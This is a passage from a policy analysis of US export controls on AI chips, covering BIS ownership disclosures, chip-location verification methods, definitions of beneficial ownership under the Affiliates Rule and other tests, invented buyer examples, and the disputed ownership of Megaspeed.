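BIS gets a fuller account from designers that apply for approval. They must provide an overview of their structure and ownership, provide a signed certification of compliance, and consent to inspections. They must also promptly report any material change, and an approved designer must ask BIS to modify its listing if control of the company changes. Under the 2025 rule, designers seeking authorized status after 13 April 2026 must also apply for approval, and that status lapses 180 days after they apply. More designers are therefore likely to describe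 their owners to BIS directly.

The questionnaire was still in force in August 2026, according to BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 743*. The November rule amended Part 743, but BIS mentions no change to the quarterly reports in its summary. Morrison Foerster explains that the change BIS does describe leaves fabricators fewer ways to overcome the presumption when a designer is neither approved nor authorized.

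BIS put the reporting duty on fabricators because only a few companies can make these chips, and they deal with many more designers. Nvidia, the server builders and the big distributors are in a similar position at the top of the server trade. The comparison is weaker further down, among the many small resellers who may be the only ones to meet a buyer like Kelapa.

### What approved data centres disclose

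Another precedent, closer to the sale of a server, is BIS's "validated end-user" programme. BIS can approve a foreign data centre in advance, and sellers can then ship controlled chips to it without a separate licence for each order. As of June 2026, BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* required an applicant to provide an overview of its "structure, ownership and business", including its subsidiaries, joint ventures and ties to governments or armed forces. The applicant also had to describe any corporate relationship with an organisation on the Entity List. Someone with authority to bind the company had to sign and date a promise to follow the programme's rules, and the company had to accept inspections by US officials.

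An overview of ownership gives more information than the fabricators' yes-or-no answer, but BIS did not specify that it must name natural persons or give their percentage stakes. An applicant in Kelapa's position might write only that Pelican Holdings owns all its shares. BIS could ask for more while it considered the application.

The duties that follow approval exceed those of an ordinary sale. Under the regulations in force in May 2026, BIS treated the information in an application as a continuing statement of fact, and the company had to report any material change promptly. Approved data centres also had to submit a chip inventory every six months, and some had to list their current customers.

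The current rules are less clear. BIS opened the programme to data centres in October 2024, then reorganised it in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS does not mention the data-centre approvals in its summary. The original programme predates the AI Diffusion Rule, so removing that rule may not have ended it.

Data centres volunteer for this scrutiny to get easier access to chips, and BIS can withdraw its approval. A reseller's customer in Malaysia has no such arrangement with BIS. The precedents are good evidence that BIS can collect ownership information from chip companies, but weaker evidence that it could do so for every sale.

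### What a filing would contain

A filing that served all these purposes could be short. The table gives a minimal version for Kelapa, assuming everyone tells the truth. Elements marked "Inferred" go beyond the published proposals and rules described above.

| Element | Entry for Kelapa | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Mr Hu as beneficial owner, Ms Ong as registered shareholder, Pelican as parent | Avellar and Grunewald; adding a date of birth or passport number is inferred |
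| Stakes | Pelican holds 100% of Kelapa, Ms Ong 100% of Pelican | Avellar and Grunewald |
| Means of control | Mr Hu provides the money and gives the orders under a private agreement | Avellar and Grunewald include corporate control; explaining how each person exercises it is inferred |
| Evidence | Share registers, the agreement, records of payments | Avellar and Grunewald require supporting material; this choice of documents is inferred |
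| Date and signatures | Kelapa signs for the facts, the seller for its checks | Avellar and Grunewald for the seller's attestation, BIS for a dated statement by the company; combining them is inferred |
| Duty to update | Kelapa reports any change of owner or control | BIS, for approved data centres; extending it to ordinary buyers is inferred |

The entry for means of control is essential here because Mr Hu owns no shares on paper. A filing that listed only names and percentages could be accurate and still leave him out.

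The duty to update addresses another form of evasion, in which someone buys the company after it has bought the chips. An honest owner could order the server and file a correct statement, and Mr Hu could buy Pelican a month later. He would then control the server, but there might be no new sale to report because it would still belong to Kelapa and stay in the same rack. Avellar and Grunewald accept that their customer checks take place before export and cannot monitor a buyer afterwards. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, argues that companies should treat compliance as an ongoing obligation. It lists opaque corporate ownership as one of three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China.

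BIS would have trouble enforcing such a duty against a company that buys only once. An approved data centre that hides a new owner can lose its approval, but Kelapa would already have its server. The main thing BIS could withhold is the next server, and Mr Hu could order that through another company.

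## The case against relying on ownership filings

Sceptics' main objection to disclosure is that someone who hides a company's owner is unlikely to name that owner on a form. If Kelapa Servers declares the nominee, Ms Ong, as its beneficial owner, BIS gets a complete filing with the wrong name.

Even an honest seller may be unable to identify a buyer's real owners. In June 2026, Asia Times quoted a pseudonymous Chinese columnist who thought that proving an overseas buyer's Chinese ownership was "far harder than it sounds", because its companies may be in several countries whose governments don't have to help the US government. The columnist was discussing the headquarters test, which requires less tracing than finding the people behind the buyer. The columnist also expected Chinese firms to respond by using more intermediaries.

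Avellar and Grunewald, who want sellers to check ownership, concede that most of their methods depend on documents that the exporter or the chips' holder supplies and could falsify. They reply that evasion becomes harder when BIS uses several checks together.

### Looking for the chips instead

Sceptics would rather spend the effort on checks that do not depend on the buyer's word. Avellar and Grunewald rated ten methods that BIS or the industry could introduce within about a year. The three they rated "high" all involve locating the chips.

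| Method | Effectiveness | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Whether the papers for a sample of chips agree |
| Comparing declared use with line of business | Low | Whether the order makes sense for the customer |
| Enhanced customer checks | Medium | Who the buyer is and who owns it |
| Audits of customer checks | Medium | Whether the seller did them properly |
| Audits of cloud providers | Medium | How much computing each customer receives |
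| Video inspections (two kinds) | Medium | Whether the chips are on site |
| On-site inspections | High | Whether the chips are on site |
| Random return requests | High | Whether the holder can produce a particular chip |
| Delay-based location checks | High | Where a working chip is |

For a return request, BIS would pick a chip by serial number and give the holder perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A delay-based check needs no shipping. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip replies using its unique cryptographic key, and the server times the round trip. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not reply to a server in Singapore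 that quickly.

Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on how reliably each method would detect violations by three kinds of adversary: a well-funded buyer with ties to a state, a commercial buyer using shell companies or intermediaries, and a broker who sells to forbidden destinations. "High" means all three would have difficulty evading the method. "Medium" means the method gives real assurance, but a sophisticated adversary can get around it. "Low" means an adversary with moderate resources could defeat it alone.

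The two authors based the ratings on their own judgement, without any testing. The ratings include no detection rates, so they cannot show how much better on-site inspections are than customer checks. Some of the high ratings also look generous. Avellar and Grunewald explain that a smuggler could delay a chip's replies to blur its position, use fast private lines to make the chip seem closer to a server, or take over one of the servers. Location checks also miss anything that happens before someone installs and connects the chip. Prosecutors allege that smugglers have already fooled inspectors with dummy servers.

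An unverified ownership field has no separate rating. It would probably rate about the same as document checks, which Avellar and Grunewald expect to work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication. It could merit the "medium" rating that enhanced customer checks received only if sellers verified the answers.

Defenders of disclosure can also point out that checking where chips are does not show who is using them. If Kelapa keeps its server in Malaysia and the Chinese firm uses it over the internet, an inspector will find every chip in place. Inspectors also need records of which chips should be there to tell whether any are missing. But those records could serve that purpose with only company names in them, so the need for them supports filings in general more than it supports naming owners.

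Avellar and Grunewald cite nuclear inspections as a warning. The International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on routine visits to facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It later began to use a much broader range of information about each country. Ownership records could similarly be one of several sources of information about chip buyers, provided that BIS treats them as leads to investigate.

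### Ten real alarms and 49 false ones

Even a fairly good check can produce mostly false alarms if few buyers are fronts. Suppose BIS receives 1,000 ownership filings, 20 of them from front companies. A check that catches half of the fronts will flag 10 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 980 honest buyers, it adds 49 false alarms. Only about one in six of the 59 flagged companies is a front, and the 10 fronts that weren't flagged get through.

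The result depends heavily on the assumptions, all of which are invented:

| Change to the example | Fronts flagged | Honest buyers flagged | Share of flags that are right | Fronts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 49 | 17% | 10 |
| Check wrongly flags 1% instead of 5% | 10 | about 10 | 50% | 10 |
| Check catches 80% of fronts instead of half | 16 | 49 | 25% | 4 |
| BIS checks only the 200 riskiest filings, which include 16 fronts | 8 | about 9 | 47% | 12 |
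| Smugglers adapt, and the check catches 10% of fronts | 2 | 49 | 4% | 18 |

Passport numbers reduce false alarms by preventing mistaken matches, and fuller company records help catch more fronts by revealing hidden ties. In this example, passport numbers improve the accuracy of the flags more, because there are so many honest buyers that even a small error rate produces dozens of false alarms.

Narrowing the scope improves accuracy almost as much, but BIS misses two more front companies than before. Four of the fronts are among the 800 filings that nobody checks. The improvement also depends on BIS knowing which filings are risky. If it picked 200 at random, the share of correct flags would stay at about 17 percent.

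The last row should worry supporters of disclosure most. Smugglers can learn what triggers a flag and choose nominees with clean records, while honest companies keep making the same mistakes.

Supporters can reply that the check may be worthwhile even if only one flag in six is correct. A false alarm means some questions and a delay for an honest buyer, whereas a single front company could obtain thousands of chips. Since two alleged schemes dominate Epoch AI's database of diversions, catching one large front could justify many wasted enquiries. But the people behind the largest orders can also pay for the best concealment, so the check may mostly catch small fronts.

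### Who would read the filings

If each flag took a week to resolve, the 59 flags in the example would take one investigator more than a year, most of it spent on honest companies. The head of BIS told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the agency's enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The enforcement unit had 299 positions and $122 million for fiscal 2026, and only 25 enforcement officials were stationed overseas.

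*Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 585 funded positions at BIS in fiscal 2024, about 9 percent of them vacant. The part of BIS that handles licences had 218 positions, one more than in 2013, although BIS had taken on more work on Russia, China and firearms exports. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan.

The administration wants to nearly double BIS's budget, from the $235 million Congress gave it for fiscal 2026 to $450 million for fiscal 2027, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* by the trade lawyer Torres (2026). The request would raise the enforcement unit to 669 positions and put 65 enforcement officials overseas. It includes 57 positions for generating leads and prosecuting cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. Those staff would probably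 make the most use of owners' names.

Congress had not settled the funding by early December 2026. In May, the House Appropriations Committee included the full $450 million in its bill, according to its summary of the *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*. The Senate committee's draft of 12 November, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), would provide $414.2 million, still 76 percent more than the year before. Meanwhile, the government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026). Such laws usually keep agencies' funding at about the previous year's level.

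BIS asked for $303 million and 830 positions in the *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) and got $68 million less. Both committees have come much closer to the request this time. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FY27 BIS PBR Funding Letter* (2026) urged Congress to approve the increase, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that new agents would bring in more in fines than they cost, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). But Kessler's examples of recent penalties came from large companies, including $252 million from Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment. BIS would have trouble collecting anything from a Malaysian front company with no assets.

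More money for enforcement might not get the filings read. When a seller names Kelapa's owner in a licence application, the licensing staff see the name first, and they must now also process applications for Malaysia and four other countries. *More Guards, No Guides*, an article by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, describes the requested increase as almost entirely for enforcement. Kessler requested 38 more positions on the licensing side, for engineers and technical experts who would support enforcement.

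Avellar and Grunewald answer the staffing objection with automation as well as accredited auditors. They expect language models to do much of the document review. Software could search 1,000 filings for a repeated owner in seconds, but a person would still have to find out whether the match mattered. BIS would also need searchable records. GAO found that information relevant to licence applications was spread over several classified and unclassified systems, and that the other departments reviewing applications could not readily access all of it.

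Avellar and Grunewald accept that even $450 million would not fully close the gap in resources. The staffing objection is therefore strong against requiring a long questionnaire for every sale, but weaker against requiring a few fields that software can compare. It also applies to the sceptics' own plans, because on-site inspections are labour-intensive and 25 officials cannot visit many data centres.

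### The burden on honest companies

An honest data-centre company may have investment funds from several countries among its shareholders, and each fund may have investors of its own. Working out who ultimately owns such a company could take weeks, while it would take Kelapa only a minute to give a false answer.

The chip industry has complained about similar duties. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked for "straightforward compliance obligations" in its comments on BIS's rule requiring chip fabricators to investigate and report on their customers. It also warned that US export controls were causing many customers to turn to foreign suppliers. The association's members account for more than 99 percent of the US chip industry's revenue, and about 70 percent of the industry's revenue comes from customers abroad. But the warning was about export controls in general, and the association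 gave no figures for the cost of checking customers.

Most of its specific requests were for exemptions. It wanted BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to train AI models. It also asked for relief for small prototype batches, and suggested a limit of 600 unpackaged chips or 10 silicon wafers per customer in each shared production run. It wanted BIS's approval of a US parent company to cover wholly owned subsidiaries, since the parent was responsible for the checks. None of its requests on the fabricator rules concerned the quarterly customer reports or their questions about ownership.

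This suggests that large manufacturers can cope with some ownership questions, but it is weaker evidence about small resellers, which have fewer compliance staff and would do much of the work under a rule for all chip sales. They may also get less help than before. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) finds that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry, and proposes steps to keep the resulting burden manageable.

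Supporters of disclosure would limit the burden by order size or risk, much as the trade association proposed for prototypes. Avellar and Grunewald would reserve enhanced customer checks for high-risk sales. They also suggest limiting a separate check on how customers use their chips, with a threshold that BIS reassesses periodically or ties to the computing power produced each year. This would keep the check from gradually covering ordinary buyers as chips improve.

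An exemption that is harmless for small prototype batches could also let through Mr Hu's five orders of 200 finished H100s. To stop him, BIS would have to set the limit low or collect owners' names for small orders too, and either would bring back some of the paperwork.

The fear of losing customers is probably weaker for the best AI chips than for chips in general. Another Chinese commentator quoted by Asia Times in June judged that Huawei's best AI chip could only match the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for China. If that is still roughly true, a buyer that switched to Huawei to avoid naming its owners would lose a lot of performance. This gap matters less for buyers of weaker chips, who have more suppliers to choose from.

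### Leaks of personal data and customer lists

A leak of owners' dates of birth or passport numbers could expose wealthy people to fraud or extortion. The filings would also show who buys which chips, from whom and in what quantity. A reseller's competitors or its own distributor could use that information to approach its customers directly.

The usual reply is that the filings can be confidential, as export declarations already are. Under Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, a reseller would upload its customer's details directly to BIS, so it would not have to show them to its distributor. European court rulings against open ownership registers are also less relevant to confidential filings, because they concerned public access.

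Confidentiality does not protect against hackers or careless staff, and the proposal would give more people access to owners' details. Sellers would keep copies, auditors would review them, and some sellers would pass them to commercial screening companies. Foreign governments may want them too. Malaysia has already asked Washington who imports Nvidia's chips, and would have more reason to do so if BIS also knew who owned the importers.

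BIS could reduce the risk by letting buyers send passport details directly to the agency instead of to sellers. But sellers could not then verify owners' identity documents, so BIS would have to do it. Avellar and Grunewald assigned that check to sellers because BIS lacks the staff.

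## Who counts as an owner

A rule on ownership filings has to define "owner". Kelapa Servers is an easy case because Mr Hu ultimately owns all of its shares. But most companies have several investors, lenders and managers, so two honest people using different definitions could name different owners for the same buyer.

### Five tests

Governments already use several definitions of an owner, for two purposes. The US government uses two tests to decide whether to restrict a company because of who owns it: BIS's Affiliates Rule for exports, and a test from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) for sanctions. Three other definitions determine which natural persons count as a company's beneficial owners. They come from the Corporate Transparency Act, a 2021 US law; the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering; and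 the European Union.

| Test | Ownership threshold | Control without shares | Adding stakes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS Affiliates Rule (suspended) | 50% or more, held by restricted parties | Does not count, but is a warning sign | Yes, across all restricted owners |
| Treasury sanctions | 50% or more, held by sanctioned parties | Does not count | Yes, across all sanctioned owners |
| Corporate Transparency Act | 25% or more | Counts | Only stakes that one person owns or controls |
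| FATF | Each country chooses, up to 25% | Counts | One person's stakes, or those of people acting together |
| EU | More than 25%; from July 2027, 25% or more | Counts | One person's stakes, through every chain of companies |

OFAC began adding together the stakes of separate sanctioned owners in August 2014, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2014).

The Corporate Transparency Act uses the broadest definition of control. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022), the regulation that put the act into effect, defines a beneficial owner as anyone who owns or controls at least 25 percent of a company or exercises "substantial control" over it. Senior officers have substantial control, as does anyone who can appoint or remove them or most of the board, or who has substantial influence over important decisions. Control can come through a loan, a nominee or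 an informal understanding. The Treasury has since ended reporting for American companies and owners, and 20 states are suing to reverse that, but BIS could still use the definition.

Under FATF's standard, a company first looks for people with a controlling share of the ownership, then for anyone who controls it by other means. If it finds nobody, it names its senior manager.

### How the Affiliates Rule works

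BIS introduced the Affiliates Rule on 29 September 2025 because companies on the Entity List could get around the list's restrictions by forming new companies abroad. Until then, the restrictions applied to a listed company and its branches in the same country, but not to its legally separate subsidiaries. To restrict a new subsidiary, BIS had to find it and list it by name.

The US rule in the Federal Register (2025) extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. A listed party is one on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, or one under certain Treasury sanctions. A seller has to add up the stakes of all listed owners, even if the owners are unrelated. If one listed firm owns 35 percent of a buyer and another owns 15 percent, the rule covers the buyer.

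The whole company is then subject to the strictest restrictions that apply to any of its owners. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb gives the example of a company owned 45 percent by a military end user and 10 percent by a party on the Entity List. The company faces the broader restrictions that apply to the 10 percent owner. OFAC, by contrast, generally combines the stakes of different owners only if they are under the same type of sanctions.

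If a seller knows that a listed party has a stake in the buyer but not how large it is, Red Flag 29, which the rule adds to BIS's list of warning signs, requires the seller to find out. If it cannot, it must apply for any licence that a sale to the listed owner would need, unless an exception applies. Cleary Gottlieb warns that a seller's old screening records may trigger this duty, even if they date from when a minority stake had no legal effect.

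Liability is strict, as it is under the headquarters test, and BIS considers what the seller knew only when setting the penalty. But the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) points out that no screening tool has complete ownership data, and it doubts that full compliance is feasible if BIS penalises sellers whose tools missed an owner.

BIS expected the rule to produce only 245 extra licence applications a year across all goods, or about one per working day. That estimate excludes searches that find no listed owner, which probably account for most of the work.

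The rule covers only foreign companies, so a listed firm can own all of an American company without the rule restricting what that company buys. The rule would probably still cover the American company's subsidiary in Malaysia, because the listed firm owns it indirectly. Kharon explains that the restrictions pass from a listed company to the companies it owns, but not to its parent.

Sister companies fall outside the rule for the same reason. Mr Hu owns both Kelapa and Merbau Racks, another of his five buyers. If BIS listed Kelapa, the rule would not restrict Merbau unless BIS also listed Merbau or Mr Hu. To do either, BIS would first have to link the two companies.

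### The suspension

The rule was in force for six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended it for a year as part of a trade deal with China. BIS then extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 without considering the public comments on the rule, which it will take up in later rulemaking. According to Kharon, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled the extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader agreement with China.

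The law firm Husch Blackwell explains in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* that BIS wrote the first suspension so that the rule would return automatically. The extension only postpones the date, so the rule will return in January unless BIS acts again.

Some members of Congress want to take the decision away from BIS. Fortnam (2025), in *Rep. McCaul plans legislation to create '50 percent' Entity List rule*, reported that Representative Michael McCaul was preparing a bill soon after the suspension began. A House bill listed on Congress.wiki would require the Commerce Secretary to apply the 50 percent test to companies on the Entity List and the Military End-User List. That would make it harder for the administration to trade the test away in negotiations with China.

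For AI chips, the headquarters test already covers the subsidiaries of Chinese groups. The rule's suspension matters more for BIS-listed companies based elsewhere. If one of the Singapore companies that BIS listed in November 2026 set up a subsidiary in Japan, a seller could probably supply the subsidiary without a licence. If the subsidiary was acting as a front for its parent, the sale would probably break the law even while the rule is suspended, according to BIS guidance quoted by Kharon, but the seller would first have to discover the arrangement.

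### Why 25 percent can count when 49 percent does not

A firm on a restricted-party list often owns a buyer through another company. BIS and OFAC check each company in the chain, starting at the top, rather than multiplying the percentages. If restricted parties own at least half of a company, that company counts as restricted, and so does its whole stake in the next one. If they own less than half, its stake counts for nothing.

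The table applies the method to several chains. H is a holding company between the listed firm and the buyer.

| Who owns what | Multiplied stake | Does the Affiliates Rule cover the buyer? |
|---|---|---|
| Listed firm owns 50% of H, and H owns 50% of the buyer | 25% | Yes |
| Listed firm owns 49% of H, and H owns all of the buyer | 49% | No |
| Listed firm owns 50% of H, H owns 50% of a second holding company, which owns 50% of the buyer | 12.5% | Yes |
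| Listed firm owns 49% of H and 40% of the buyer, and H owns the other 60% | 69.4% | Probably not |

In the first chain, the listed firm owns half of H, so H counts as restricted. H owns half of the buyer, so the buyer counts as restricted too. In the second chain, the listed firm owns only 49% of H, so H does not count as restricted and its stake in the buyer does not make the buyer restricted.

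In the last chain, the listed firm holds 40 percent directly and 29.4 percent through H (49 percent of 60 percent), for a total of 69.4 percent. Only the direct 40 percent counts, because H is excluded. The law firm Davis Polk uses these figures to explain OFAC's practice. It notes that BIS has not explicitly adopted this part of the method but will probably follow it, since BIS says it is adopting OFAC's test.

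The method lets a seller stop tracing a branch of the ownership chart as soon as it reaches a company in which restricted parties clearly own less than half. But it also lets a listed firm stay below the threshold by holding 49 percent. BIS treats a significant minority stake as a warning sign that calls for more checks, so such a buyer should still attract attention if the seller knows about the stake.

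From July 2027, EU companies will multiply the percentages along each chain and add up the results. If a natural person took the listed firm's place, that person would count as an owner under the EU test in the first, second and fourth chains. In the third, the stake would be too small to count by itself. Each method therefore covers some owners that the other does not.

### One buyer under every test

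The tests differ most when no one has a large stake. Langsat Compute is another invented Malaysian buyer:

| Person or firm | Shares in Langsat | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Mr Lim | 24% | Investor |
| Ms Rao | 24% | Investor |
| Firm A, on the Entity List | 22% | Investor |
| Firm B, on the Entity List | 20% | Investor |
| Mr Teo | 10% | Investor |
| Ms Zhao | None | Lends most of the money, and can appoint or remove the only director |
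| Mr Salleh | None | The director, who runs the company for a salary |

Firms A and B each have thousands of small shareholders, so no individual has a large stake through either of them.

The Affiliates Rule would not cover Langsat even if it were in force, because the two listed firms own 42 percent between them. A seller that knew about their stakes would have to look into the risk that the chips were really for one of the firms. If Firm A bought Mr Teo's shares, the total would rise to 52 percent and the rule would apply. Ms Zhao's power over the director would not change the percentage, even if she were on the Entity List.

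**Treasury sanctions.** The answer is the same. If the Treasury had sanctioned both firms, 42 percent would still be too little to block Langsat.

Under the Corporate Transparency Act, Langsat would name Mr Salleh because he is its senior officer, and probably Ms Zhao because she can replace the whole board, which is a listed form of substantial control. However, the regulation exempts a creditor whose control comes solely from a right to repayment or from loan terms that protect that right. Ms Zhao could argue that she needs power over the director to protect her loan. The argument would be weaker if she also chose Langsat's customers, and it would fail if she could convert the loan into a large block of shares.

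Under the FATF test with a 25 percent threshold, nobody qualifies by ownership. Langsat would then move to the second step and name Ms Zhao, who controls it by other means. If it overlooked her, it would name Mr Salleh as senior manager, and the filing would still look complete.

**EU.** Ms Zhao is again the beneficial owner, because the new EU regulation expressly treats the right to appoint or remove most of the board as a form of control.

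Langsat would have no owners to list on a chip filing that asked only for those with 25 percent or more. The headquarters test would not help either, since Langsat is based in Malaysia and has no parent company.

### What a lower threshold adds

Lowering the threshold for Langsat to 20 percent would add Mr Lim, Ms Rao and the two listed firms to the filing. Lowering it to 10 percent would also add Mr Teo. The filing would then list every shareholder but still leave out Ms Zhao.

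The names of the listed firms would be valuable to BIS, which could get them without lowering the general threshold. It could ask for any known stake that a listed party holds, however small, and set a higher threshold for everyone else. If the Affiliates Rule returned, Red Flag 29 would already require sellers to work out the size of such stakes.

A lower threshold is more useful against nominees. Suppose Mr Hu divides a buyer's shares among nominees so that none of them is large enough to report. A truthful filing would still name him, because he controls all the shares, but if he lies there is no nominee's name for BIS to compare with other filings. The lower the threshold, the more nominees he needs:

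| Report anyone with at least | Most holders a company could have to name | Fewest nominees needed to stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 4 | 5 |
| 15% | 6 | 7 |
| 10% | 10 | 11 |
| 5% | 20 | 21 |

Lowering the disclosure threshold from 25 to 10 percent therefore raises the number of nominees needed to stay below it from five to 11 for each company. It also raises costs for honest buyers, especially when their shareholders are themselves companies and someone has to trace each one. Most of the additional owners disclosed will be passive investors with no say in where the chips go.

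In 2025, BIS asked for comments on whether to lower the Affiliates Rule's 50 percent ownership threshold. It had chosen 50 percent largely because exporters already used that figure for Treasury sanctions. That is a good reason to keep it for deciding who needs a licence, but a weaker reason to use it for a disclosure form, because sellers don't already report to BIS everyone who owns half of a buyer.

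The EU's new regulation lets the European Commission lower the ownership threshold for riskier kinds of company, normally to 15 percent or less. BIS could likewise use 25 percent for ordinary chip orders and 10 percent for large ones, although buyers could avoid the lower threshold by splitting large orders, as Mr Hu did.

### What a control test adds

Ms Zhao counts as an owner only under tests that include control. Mr Hu also counts under those tests when nominees hold all the shares, since FinCEN's definition covers control through "formal or informal" arrangements with nominees. A control test may sometimes reveal the user too. If a Chinese firm's contract with Kelapa lets one of the firm's executives decide what Kelapa buys and whom it serves, that executive has a form of substantial control. An ordinary contract to rent servers would not give the executive that control.

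The drawback is uncertainty. Greenleaf Trust complains in *Corporate Transparency Act* (2025) that FinCEN defines substantial control so broadly that companies end up guessing whom to report. At Langsat, for example, Mr Lim and Ms Rao have 48 percent of the votes between them, and careful lawyers could disagree about whether either has "substantial influence" over important decisions.

Misjudging control matters more under a licensing rule than on a disclosure form. Under a licensing rule, the seller may make an illegal sale, and under strict liability it could be penalised for an honest mistake. This is a strong argument for a fixed percentage in the Affiliates Rule. On a disclosure form, a cautious company can add Mr Lim's name, and the main drawback is that BIS has one more person to screen. FinCEN's regulation punishes only wilful false reports and wilful failures to report, so an honest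 misjudgement is not an offence.

A chip filing could define control more broadly than a licensing rule does. It would work better with a short list of specific questions, such as who can replace the directors, who provided most of the money and who can decide where the servers go. A bank or a managing director can answer these more reliably than a question about "substantial influence", and prosecutors would find it easier to prove that an answer was false.

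The due diligence that BIS expects under the November 2026 chip rule already partly resembles a control test. BIS's summary of the rule gives no minimum ownership percentage and does not define control. Read literally, "any direct or indirect ownership" covers a single share. That might work as an instruction to investigate, but a filing would need a clearer limit.

### Public companies, funds, trusts and governments

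Some buyers have no individual owner to name, and others have thousands. FinCEN's regulation exempts many of these buyers, but BIS could not safely copy all of the exemptions.

**Publicly traded companies** have constantly changing shareholders. The regulation exempts companies with shares registered under US securities law, as well as subsidiaries they wholly own or control. If such a company has a stake in a business that must report, the business can name the company instead of an individual. A chip filing could also name the company, along with its stock exchange and any large shareholders who have already disclosed their stakes. Since Chinese groups can also list their shares in New York, a public listing should not excuse a buyer from the headquarters test.

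The regulation also exempts larger businesses, defined as those with a US office, more than 20 full-time employees in the country and over $5 million in US sales. Extending this exemption to chip buyers would be a mistake, because a front company can have real staff and customers. At $50,000 per chip, the price in the smuggling case that Grunewald and Fist described, it would reach $5 million by selling about 100 H100s.

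**Investment funds** may have hundreds of investors who never hear about a server order. For certain foreign funds, the regulation requires disclosure only of the person with the most authority over strategy. This is a sensible starting point because the manager decides what the fund's companies do. But a fund in which one investor supplied 90 percent of the money is more like a private holding company, and a chip filing should name that investor too.

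The Treasury has exempted companies from naming any owner who is a US person, as shown in Cadwalader's *Reports of beneficial ownership information* (2025), a marked-up copy of the regulation. Under the final rule of August 2026, a foreign fund need not name anyone if only US persons control it, according to Fox Rothschild's *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting*. If BIS copied this exemption, Mr Hu could keep his buyers' filings blank by hiring American nominees.

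**Trusts** separate the person who manages the property from the people who benefit from it. Suppose Mr Hu puts Pelican Holdings, Kelapa's parent, into a trust with a professional trustee. Under the US rule on bank customers (eCFR), the trustee counts as the owner of the trust's shares, so a bank might record only the trustee's name. FinCEN's definition would also cover Mr Hu if he could revoke the trust or withdraw most of its assets, or if he were the only person entitled to its income and capital.

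He could avoid those conditions by adding his children as beneficiaries and giving up his right to revoke the trust, but he would still count under the control test if he continued to tell the trustee what to do. FATF takes a simpler approach to trusts and generally requires the names of the settlor who created the trust, the trustees, any protector who supervises them, and the beneficiaries. Chip filings could use the same list, so no one would have to decide which of them is the "real" owner.

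**Governments** have no beneficial owner in the usual sense. If a state owns the buyer, FATF's final step is to name a senior manager, who may have little to do with the decision to buy chips. BIS would find it more useful to know which government and which ministry or state fund owns the shares, and who can appoint the board.

The Affiliates Rule's gap for sister companies also arises under state ownership. A Chinese state holding company could own both a listed chip designer and a data-centre company in Japan. The rule would not restrict the data centre, because the holding company is not listed. The Federal Register text advises sellers to be careful with the parents of listed companies, but sellers can follow that advice only if they know who the parent is. The headquarters test would cover this data centre because of its Chinese parent. It would not cover the same arrangement under a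 state fund in a country outside the embargo, but a filing that named the fund could alert BIS to the connection.

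## Megaspeed and the limits of the public ownership record

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing, is the largest chip buyer whose ownership is in dispute. According to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), Bloomberg found that the company had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, about 136,000 chips, by November 2025. US officials suspect that some of the chips went on to China. Nvidia and Megaspeed deny this, and nobody has proved it.

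If a Chinese company was still Megaspeed's parent when the chips were shipped, the sales needed US licences even if every chip stayed in Malaysia.

### Three owners in one year

Megaspeed was founded in 2015, before it had a chip business, and was then called 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). It was the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company, until 2023, when it changed hands twice.

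| Period | Direct owner | Who was behind that owner |
|---|---|---|
| Until about March 2023 | 7Road | Investors including Chinese central and local governments |
| About March to November 2023 | Huang Le Ltd, British Virgin Islands | Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang |
| Since November 2023 | A Singapore shell company | Tan Yong Pong, also known as James Tan |

The first row comes from corporate records that reporters reviewed for The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). The second comes from Bloomberg, as relayed by Thairath Online. The third comes from Singapore ownership documents, found by The New York Times, that name James Tan as the shell company's owner.

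That shell company is probably Swiftdata. *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* (Liang, 2026) identified it as Megaspeed's parent. A year earlier, *THE MEGASPEED MYSTERY* (Cheong and Lim, 2025) reported that James Tan owned a company called Monster Investment. Both companies have had addresses in Jurong East, a district of Singapore, but that is not enough to show that they are the same company.

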